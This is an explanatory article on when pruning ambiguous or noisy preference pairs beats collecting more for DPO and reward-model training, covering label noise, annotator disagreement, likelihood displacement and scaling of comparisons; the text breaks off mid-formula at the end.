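# When pruning preference data outperforms collecting more of it

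## Preference pairs and the choice between pruning and collecting

Developers teach a language model to answer the way people want partly by training it on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as preferred (the chosen response) and the other as rejected. Public datasets hold tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, and many are doubtful because the two responses are about equally good or the label is wrong. A team that finds doubtful pairs can prune the dataset, discarding part of it by a rule before training, or leave it alone and pay for more pairs.

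| | Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pair | Do "How can you determine the pH of rainwater?" and "How can you determine the pH level of rainwater?" ask the same thing? | Yes. Only the wording differs. | Ooh ooh! Hi there! So pH is a number for how yucky or yummy water is! |
| Ambiguous pair | Which programming language should a biologist learn first? | Python. It is easy to read and useful well beyond biology. | R. It is made for statistics, and many biologists already share code in it. |

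The first pair is condensed from an example in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which took it from a public dataset. The second is invented. Nearly all careful judges would give the first pair the same label, but they would disagree about the second, so a dataset with one label per pair would record only the taste of whoever labeled it.

### Where the labels come from

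The company Anthropic published an early and much-copied way of asking people. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two responses at each turn. Their first batch held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from sessions in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the worse one. Workers also marked how strong each preference was, and the team kept a comparison only if the mark was above the weakest level. So some pruning of ambiguous pairs took place at collection. Even so, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of some 320 pairs, where coin flips would give 50%. (They suspected that the sample was a poor one.)

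Human labels are slow and expensive. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a small contract with a data vendor that costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a batch each week. Buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches than the later ones. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) repeats an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference labels for Llama 2.

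Many teams therefore use a model to judge responses. UltraFeedback, the dataset behind much of the research on pruning, was built this way. According to *VickreyFeedback* (2024), it has 63,967 instructions with four responses each, and GPT-4 rated every response from one to five on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A later version averages the four ratings. Lambert explains that the usual way to make a pair is to match the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. A response that averages 4.50 may therefore be paired with one that averages 4.25, and that pair counts as much in training as a pair rated 4.50 and 1.50.

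Preference pairs also become outdated. Lambert stresses that preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, which practitioners call on-policy data. New pairs can meet that condition, but pruning an old dataset cannot make its responses more recent.

### From a pair to a trained model

Most methods for learning from pairs rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every response a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

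P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The margin is the difference in score between the chosen and the rejected response. The formula gives 50% for a margin of 0, 55% for 0.2, 88% for 2 and 98% for 4. The model therefore allows for ambiguity, since labels are close to coin flips when two responses score nearly the same. But *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the formula has no outcome for a tie, so one response always has to win.

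The formula can be used to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the pairs, which pushes the chosen score above the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the language model being aligned, so that its responses get higher scores. Bai and colleagues checked the formula against held-out labels and found that reward models trained on helpfulness data matched its predictions closely.

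*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, known as DPO, which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. For one pair the loss is:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

- x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response (the winner) and y_l the rejected one (the loser).
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters θ, gives to response y after prompt x.
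- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training.
- β is a positive constant, such as 0.01 or 0.1, that controls how far the policy may move from the reference model.
- log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the function defined above.

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, the score that the policy itself assigns to a response. Their difference is the implicit margin.

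This example uses the rainwater pair part-way through training, with β = 0.1 and made-up log-probabilities. The chosen response has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The rejected response has log-probabilities of −55 and −52, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. The margin is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

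The size of the next update depends on the weight σ(−margin), which has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38 because the policy has partly learned this pair. If someone had swapped the labels, the margin would be −0.5, the loss 0.97 and the weight 0.62. A wrong label thus produces a larger update than a right one, and that update grows as the policy gets better at the correct ranking.

Ambiguous pairs harm training differently. If a share γ of judges would prefer the chosen response, the ideal implicit margin is log [γ / (1 − γ)]. This is zero for an even split, so the policy should keep the reference model's odds between the two responses. But a single label pushes the margin in one direction for as long as training lasts. These pushes should cancel over many similar pairs, which is the best argument for leaving ambiguous pairs in a large dataset. In practice, the cancelling seems to be either incomplete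 or harmful in itself. When Chen and colleagues added near-tied pairs to clear ones in translation and summarisation, the policy stayed closer to the reference model and did its task worse. They also quote Meta's account of training Llama 3, for which the company discarded pairs with similar responses.

### Ambiguous pairs and difficult pairs

A pair is ambiguous if its margin is small or if annotators split over it. The margin depends on which model scores the pair. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) compared margins from an external reward model with implicit margins on UltraFeedback and found only a weak correlation. Some pairs with a high implicit margin had a strongly negative margin under the reward model.

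A pair is difficult if a given model fails to learn to rank it. Gao and colleagues measured difficulty by validation loss. They trained a model with DPO on half of a dataset and computed the DPO loss on each pair in the other half. A pair can be difficult for a model even when its label is unambiguous. One of their examples asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response is correct and the rejected one is about ten times too small. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this pair sat near the 60th percentile of validation loss, around the point where adding harder pairs began to hurt performance.

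The two properties overlap, since Gao and colleagues judged two of the three hardest pairs they printed to be mislabelled. Across a whole dataset, though, margins looked much the same for easy, medium and difficult pairs, whether they came from GPT-4 or a reward model. A rule that removes pairs with small rating margins will therefore discard largely different data from a rule that removes pairs with high validation losses, even if both are called filtering out hard examples.

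### Four comparisons

"Pruning works" can mean that the pruned set beats any of four rivals.

Pruned preference data is usually compared with the full dataset. Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the easier half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions, a judge preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 28.9% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a model trained with ordinary DPO on the full dataset. The 12.5% came from another group's paper, but Gao and colleagues' own side-by-side runs also favored the easier half. The benchmark table did not include a model trained on a random half, so the result cannot show how much of the gain came from choosing easier pairs and how much from training on fewer.

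A comparison with a random subset of the same size makes that separation. Deng and colleagues included one, as did Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. All figures below are win rates in per cent, and "length-controlled" means corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Source and dataset | Selected pairs | Random, same number | Whole set |
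|---|---|---|---|
| Deng: UltraFeedback, 6,000 pairs, length-controlled | 19.5 | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| Deng: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), 2,000 pairs | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 |
| Deng: HH (Anthropic's dialogues), 2,000 pairs | 90.3 | 84.3 | 92.0 |
| Qi: Skywork, a tenth of the pairs, length-controlled | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| Qi: SHP (human preferences), a tenth of the pairs, length-controlled | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |

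On Skywork, training on a random tenth of the pairs gives more than half of the selected tenth's improvement over the full dataset. On TL;DR, 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset by almost ten points, and differences in pair quality can't explain that gain because the pairs were chosen blindly. The two groups also used opposite selection rules. Deng and colleagues kept the pairs with the largest margins, while Qi and colleagues kept those with the smallest implicit margins. If both rules can beat the full dataset, then training on the full dataset, as done in these experiments, is a rather weak baseline.

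Training length may be part of the reason. Deng and colleagues ran two passes over every set at the same learning rate, so the model trained on all of TL;DR received at least twenty times as many updates as the one trained on 2,000 pairs. A comparison at equal compute would give both models the same number of updates, or stop the longer run at its best point. It should also count the compute used to select the pruned set. Gao and colleagues first trained six scoring models on half the data each, which at one pass per model takes as much compute as three passes over the whole dataset.

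The last baseline is the whole dataset plus the new pairs that the same money would buy. This comparison matters to a team with a budget, but most published "less is more" results use the first baseline. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), which is typical of the more careful work, tests its selection against the full data, random samples and subsets filtered by score, all drawn from a fixed pool.

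*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) comes closest to the missing experiment. Starting from 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, it generated additional pairs with language models and selected the best from the combined pool. Gemma models trained on 30,000 selected pairs scored 2.3 points higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval than the same models trained on the full set of about 60,000. The experiment collected and pruned at once, so the gain cannot be attributed to either one alone, and it did not hold spending equal. It is evidence against the idea that extra pairs are harmful in themselves, because performance on ordinary UltraFeedback data rose gradually as the dataset grew.

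### What the answer depends on

How much data a team could collect instead of pruning depends on the price of a label. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that price at about $0.06 from an AI judge and $0.67 from a person, excluding costs such as training annotators. At those prices, $6,000 buys 100,000 AI labels or about 9,000 human ones. If a team already has 60,000 pairs, the AI labels would more than double its dataset, while the human labels would add 15%.

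Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Buying those extra pairs therefore helps much more when the pool is small than when it is large.

Label noise, also called the flip rate, matters too. It is the share of labels that differ from what careful judges would settle on, and new pairs from the same source will bring more such labels. Model size also matters, since a larger model can use pairs that a smaller one cannot. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

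Pruning can be no better than the scorer that ranks the pairs, and a scorer that does well on one dataset may fail on another. Deng and colleagues ranked pairs with a single reward model, which they chose because it led its size class on a public leaderboard. Training on its top 2,000 pairs beat training on a random 2,000 by almost twenty points on TL;DR but trailed by two on HH.

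## Find out why the pairs are ambiguous

Suppose that two pairs in UltraFeedback have the same margin of 0.25 between their average ratings. (The ratings are invented.)

| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, chosen | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Pair A, rejected | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.50 |
| Pair B, chosen | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
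| Pair B, rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |

The responses in pair A differ on every criterion, but the differences nearly cancel, so a label shows how the judge trades helpfulness against truthfulness. The responses in pair B are almost equal on every criterion, so a label there shows very little. A rule that drops pairs with small margins discards both, and it can discard a lot of data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of UltraFeedback's pairs have a rating gap below 1.

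### Five causes and a test for each

*Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri et al., 2023) describes a rater as someone who gives each feature of an item a personal weight and adds up the results. Raters reach different totals because their weights differ, and a rater cannot reliably compare two items whose totals are closer than some cutoff. This explains why raters struggle with items that are nearly identical or whose differences cancel out, and why some disagreements between raters last. Pairs can also be ambiguous because annotators make mistakes or because the model being trained cannot make the distinction.

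| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical responses | Let annotators mark ties | Most of them mark a tie |
| Large differences that cancel out | Rate each criterion separately | Large gaps in opposite directions |
| Annotator mistakes | Have careful judges relabel the pair without seeing the label | The judges agree with each other and reject the label |
| Lasting disagreement between people | Have several people label the pair twice, some days apart | People repeat their own answers but differ from each other |
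| Distinctions beyond the model | Try a larger model on pairs with unanimous labels | Only the larger model ranks them correctly |

A tie option is useful because much apparent disagreement is about whether there is any difference between the answers. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers. When two annotators disagreed, one of them had called the pair a tie 63% of the time. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained experts with outside annotators on 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%, so about 85% of their disagreements involved a tie. Ties are also more common when the models being compared are closely matched. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*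 (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% for such models, against 11.4% overall.

Rating each criterion separately reveals differences that cancel out overall. *Beyond Single* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples, the preference on some criterion conflicts with the overall preference. The paper measures conflict with a preference-divergence term. For a pair labelled on one criterion, the term is the sum of the chosen response's margins on the other criteria, with the sign reversed. If pair A were labelled on helpfulness alone, the term would be −(2 − 2 − 1) = 1. A positive value means that the other criteria together favor the rejected response. DPO on the pairs with the most negative values gave a relative improvement of over 10%. However, each training label there came from a single criterion, so a label that conflicted with the other criteria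 was often wrong about overall quality. The gain is therefore weak evidence for discarding pairs with real trade-offs from a dataset whose labels already weigh all the criteria.

Mistakes and lasting disagreement look the same after one round of labelling, because in both cases two people have chosen differently. You can tell the two apart by asking the same people again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten participants, who repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent where they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The sample is small, but it suggests that people disagree with their own earlier choices nearly as often as they disagree with each other.

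In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals in ratings. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a repeated rating had moved by at least 15 points, and judged that the annotator had no real preference to report in 57% of them. These reversals don't simply average out, because in PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

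A check for mistakes should include easy pairs too, since annotators can misclick on those, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out.

To find distinctions the model can't make, a team should start with pairs on which people agree. These may be a minority. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each item, and all five agreed on only about 25% of items. On those items, a language model acting as judge got 93% of yes-or-no verdicts right, and its accuracy fell as human agreement fell. The 7% it got wrong may be beyond the model's ability, as may Gao and colleagues' long addition problem.

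Researchers can easily blame too much of a model's error on ambiguity. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 comparisons, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical ceiling. Its model reached 65.68% accuracy, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs. But the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of pairs and split two to one on the rest. A model that always gave the majority's answer would therefore match about 86% of individual labels, so ambiguity does not explain about 20 points of the error of the paper's model.

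### What people disagree about

The most detailed study of these disagreements is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers obtained the individual labels for two datasets previously released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated both responses in each. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them had marked ties or only slight preferences. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

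The researchers developed ten categories of causes using 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, then tested the categories on 50 more. A pair can have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
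| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
| Safety | 16 | 0 |
| Claimed limits on the model's abilities | 4 | 4 |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5 | 4 |
| Two different refusals | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in a response | 14 | 24 |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and more careful labelling wouldn't settle which is better. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters like this or underspecified prompts. The last category covers errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive, rather than misclicks. So most disagreement in these two datasets is not label noise in the usual sense, although the samples are small and the categories require judgement (the kappas between the researchers were just under 0.6).

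In *Diverging Preferences*, small reward-model margins were no better than guessing at identifying the pairs that strongly divide people. On a score where 0.5 is chance, standard reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49, including ones trained on every annotator's label. Models trained to predict the spread of opinion got between 0.58 and 0.65. A team that prunes by an ordinary reward model's margin will therefore leave most contested pairs in place. If it wants to find them, perhaps to protect minority views, it needs several labels per pair or a model trained on such labels to predict the spread of opinion.

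### Estimating the flip rate

A team can estimate label noise by having a second annotator label a random sample of pairs without seeing the first label. Assume that every pair has a right answer and that both annotators get it wrong independently with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 73% implies a flip rate of about 16%, and agreement of 80% implies 11%. If the 73% comes from 500 pairs, sampling error alone means the flip rate could be between about 13% and 19%. The formula applies to two-way choices, so the team should set ties aside and count them separately.

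If the annotators differ in skill, the relation becomes 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). If both groups had the same flip rate, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers would imply a rate of 25%. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' flip rate would be 37%.

Independence is a doubtful assumption for AI labels. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, and people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. The formula would put the models' flip rate near 5%. But two models that are both biased toward long answers will make the same mistakes, and the formula counts a shared mistake as agreement. Comparing the models' labels with people's is safer, though the results vary widely. *TaP* found up to 90% agreement between models and people. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, with ties allowed, GPT-4 agreed with the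 experts on 64% of pairs and with the outside annotators on 44%.

The formula assumes that every pair has the same error rate, which is false when some pairs are near-ties. If everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and the other 54% are toss-ups, agreement is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73, and the formula again gives 16%. In this case nobody has mislabelled a clear pair, but half the labels on the toss-ups would change if someone else gave them. If very careful judges could settle every toss-up, the flip rate would be 27%. In general, the formula underestimates the average error rate when the rate varies between pairs.

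Computing agreement separately for bands of pairs with similar margins is better. In the band with the largest margins, disagreement mostly reflects carelessness, and the formula works reasonably well. In the band with the smallest margins, genuine toss-ups would produce agreement near 50%, so agreement at that level doesn't prove bad work.

Repeat labels from the same people make it possible to separate slips from lasting disagreement. Let a_same be the rate at which people agree with themselves and a_diff the rate at which they agree with others. If slips are independent and equally common, then two people's settled views coincide on this share of pairs:

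s = ½ + (2·a_diff − 1) / (2·(2·a_same − 1))

If people agree with themselves 80% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, s is about 88%. Two people would then hold lasting opposite views on about 12% of pairs, and each would make mistakes on about 11% of their labels.

A team with only one label per pair can estimate the flip rate e from a fitted reward model instead. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) does this for comparisons between materials. It fits the reward model on part of the data and chooses the e that best explains the held-out labels. The probability of a recorded label is e + (1 − 2e)p, where p is the probability the model gives that label before any flipping. The same calculation on the training labels gives too low a rate. The method cannot distinguish a flip rate of e from a rate of 1 − e with the reward reversed, so it works only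 when e is below one half. It also counts the reward model's own mistakes as label noise, which is a serious weakness when the model cannot make some of the distinctions.

### How much information a pair carries

A simple reward model shows which ambiguous pairs are worth having. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w. Let x be the difference between the two responses' features. The margin is m = w·x, and under the Bradley-Terry model the first response wins with probability σ(m). If y is 1 when the first response wins and 0 otherwise, the log-likelihood of one label has the gradient (y − σ(m))x with respect to w. The average of its outer product with itself is the Fisher information:

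I(w) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) · xxᵀ

Information adds up over independent pairs, and in a large dataset the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimated weights. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) points out that a good comparison needs both an uncertain outcome and a large difference in features. The scalar σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) measures the uncertainty. It peaks at 0.25 for an exact tie and falls to 0.105 at a margin of m = 2.

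We can apply this to the two UltraFeedback pairs, using the four ratings as features with a weight of ¼ on each. Both margins are 0.25, so the scalar is 0.246 for both. But x is (2, −2, −1, 2) for pair A and (0, 0, 0, 1) for pair B. The squared lengths are 13 and 1, so pair A provides 13 times as much information in total. Pair B also provides information about only one weight. Near-ties are therefore among the most informative pairs a team can have when the responses are very different, and among the least informative when they are nearly identical.

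Shen and colleagues tested this idea on reward models built from language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, applying the formula to the last layer. On two datasets, they compared eight ways to choose which pairs to label. Two methods from classical experimental design gave strong and stable results. This supports the theory for collecting new labels, but it is less direct evidence about which existing labels to keep, since some of those are already wrong.

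### When noise is a reason to cut

Suppose that labels flip at a uniform rate e. The probability that the recorded label favors the first response becomes P = e + (1 − 2e)σ(m). For any such curve, the information that a label carries about the margin is the squared slope of P divided by P(1 − P). Since the slope is (1 − 2e)σ′(m), where σ′(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), the scalar becomes:

(1 − 2e)² σ′(m)² / (P(1 − P))

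| Margin | No flips | 20% flips everywhere | Flips concentrated near ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.010 (40% flips) |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.067 (5% flips) |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.011 (1% flips) |

Uniform noise reduces the information in every pair, but it removes a larger share from clear pairs. The near-tie keeps 36% of its information, while the pair with a margin of 2 keeps only 19%. In clean data, the weaker response wins the clear pair 12% of the time, and those upsets help to estimate the size of the margin. With 20% of labels flipped, recorded upsets rise to 27%, and about two thirds of them are errors. Uniform noise alone is therefore no reason to cut ambiguous pairs.

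*CoAct* (2026) derives the same factor and proves that the information in a noisy label never exceeds (1 − 2e)² times that in a clean one. It then counts every noisy label as (1 − 2e)² of a clean one, which is right only at an exact tie and overstates the value of noisy labels on clear pairs.

Cutting would be justified if flips concentrated near ties, as in the last column of the table, where the near-tie carries less than a sixth of the information in the pair with a margin of 2. Researchers often assume some concentration of this kind. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators who label correctly with probability σ(βΔr), where Δr is the size of the true reward gap and β sets the quality of annotation. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flips more labels where margins are small and calls this more realistic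 than uniform noise. But such errors follow the Bradley-Terry model with a rescaled margin, and near-ties remain the most informative pairs under it. Cutting is justified only if there are errors beyond those the model already accounts for.

The cutoff that Narimanzadeh and colleagues describe would produce such errors. Below the cutoff, the annotator's choice does not depend on the margin, so the slope of P is zero and the label carries no information. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate flip rate for each pair from its length, its margin and how predictable its text is to the model. Its training method gives no weight to a pair with an estimated rate of 50%.

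Biased errors are worse than random ones because more data does not remove them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the choice as σ(η + βΔ), where Δ is the reward difference, β is the annotator's attention and η is a bias unrelated to the reward, such as a habit of picking the response on the left. Halving attention cuts the information to a quarter at the same choice probability. At zero attention, the choice depends only on the bias. If annotators who cannot decide tend to pick the longer response, thousands of near-ties will teach the model to write longer responses. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, no method recovered the right direction once label flips depended on the features and reached 40%. Random flips do less harm, and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that they first pull a reward model's confidence toward 50% and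 leave its accuracy almost intact.

At a margin of exactly zero, agreement is 50% with or without excess errors, so a team can't use it to detect them. The team should instead look at how quickly agreement rises as the margin grows. If the margins are on the Bradley-Terry scale, two honest annotators agree 61% of the time at a margin of 1. If 40% of their labels were flipped at random, they would agree only 50% of the time.

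### Likelihood displacement

Near-copies can be worth cutting under DPO even when every label is right. The DPO loss depends only on the implicit margin, so the policy can reduce the loss while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls a fall in the probability of chosen responses "likelihood displacement".

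Suppose two similar responses have log-probabilities of −42 (chosen) and −43 (rejected) under the reference model, and −45 and −50 after some training with β = 0.1. The implicit rewards are −0.3 and −0.7, so the margin is 0.4 and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.51. But the policy is now about 20 times less likely to write the chosen response.

The lost probability has to go to other responses. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, on single prompts with one-word answers. When the chosen answer was "No" and the rejected answer was "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most probability.

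Their explanation starts from the vectors a model uses to score possible next words. A DPO update moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chosen word "No" has the vector (1, 1), the rejected word "Never" has (1.5, 0), and "Yes" has (−1, 1). The direction is then (−0.5, 1), because the subtraction more than cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share. The scores change in proportion to 0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and 1.5 for "Yes". If the starting probabilities are 85%, 5% and 10%, the average change is about 0.54. "No" gains less than the average, so its probability falls, while the probability of "Yes" rises.

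For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). They sum the model's internal states over the tokens of each response to get a vector c for the chosen response and r for the rejected one. The score is c·r − c·c, and a higher score predicts more displacement. They trained three models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability when the scores were lowest. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, so a search for near-duplicate wording may miss the harmful pairs. The raw score also tends to be high when the rejected response is the longer one, so Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version for filtering.

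They then tried to train models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and in over 70% of cases both were refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores raised refusal rates instead. Training on fewer pairs also means fewer updates, which could explain a smaller drop but not a rise. The benefit lasted until about 15% of the pairs were kept, and beyond that refusal rates fell again. Adding a loss term that trains directly on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

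Later work supports parts of this account. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how lowering the probability of one response can also lower that of another with a related meaning. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the logarithm in the loss amplifies the effect of the rejected response. Displacement also tends to persist. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass over the data kept losing it in each of the next three. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little decline when training included a term on the chosen responses, but it did not test the same setup without that term.

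The harm from displacement depends on which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general instruction-following, because those responses may be just as good. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that earlier studies found that DPO hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct.

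On ordinary chat data, the evidence against small margins is less specific. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating margin and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Results on AlpacaEval 2 got steadily worse as the margins shrank. Pang and colleagues suggest displacement as a reason, but wrong labels near ties would produce the same pattern. The small-margin group also mixes pairs of nearly identical responses with pairs of very different responses whose strengths offset each other, so the experiment cannot show which kind of pair worsened the results.

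## Estimate what more comparisons would buy

Each doubling of a preference dataset costs twice as much as the last, so a team needs to know how much the next one would gain. Aouad and colleagues measured the gain over about nine doublings, from 600 comparisons to 300,000.

They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, in place of human annotators and treated its scores as the true quality of a response (the gold reward). They took 1,000 prompts from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and grouped the responses into 300 pairs per prompt. The gold model labelled the pairs. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on those labels.

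To test each proxy, Aouad and colleagues sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and kept the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-N). Choosing among more responses raises the gold reward at first but can eventually lower it, because the chosen response is increasingly one whose proxy score is too high. They therefore recorded the peak gain in gold reward for each proxy.

The peak gain of the smallest proxy closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are fitted constants. This curve explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, against 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and statistical tests could not distinguish it from √(log M) for this proxy. For the two larger proxies, the tests favored √(log M).

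The constants cancel when we calculate each step's share of the total gain. √(log 600) is 2.529, √(log 150,000) is 3.452 and √(log 300,000) is 3.551. The last doubling, from 150,000 to 300,000, therefore brings (3.551 − 3.452) / (3.551 − 2.529), or about a tenth, of the gain from the whole 500-fold increase.

| Step | Comparisons added | Share of the gain from 600 to 300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 1,200 | 600 | 13% |
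| 9,600 to 19,200 | 9,600 | 11% |
| 150,000 to 300,000 | 150,000 | 10% |
| 300,000 to 600,000 (extrapolated) | 300,000 | 9% |

The gain from each doubling of the dataset stays fairly steady, but it is spread over more and more comparisons. On this curve, a comparison in the last doubling adds less than 1/300 as much as one in the first.

The experiment increased the number of prompts and training updates along with the number of comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts, and the proxy trained on it for one update. The largest covered 1,000 prompts, and the proxy trained for 500 updates, so some of the early gain may come from longer training. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. They used best-of-N, which only selects among responses that an existing policy writes.

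A team can fit the same curve to its own data. Suppose it has 60,000 pairs and trains on random subsets of 7,500, 15,000 and 30,000 as well as the whole set, tuning the training length each time. If the win rate rises by 6 points from the smallest subset to the whole set, the curve predicts another 1.9 points from doubling to 120,000. A curve in log M predicts 2.0, so the choice of curve hardly matters. If the win rate stopped rising between 30,000 and 60,000, more pairs from the same source are probably not worth buying.

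### Where the ceiling comes from

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit on the average gain in true reward over the base policy:

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

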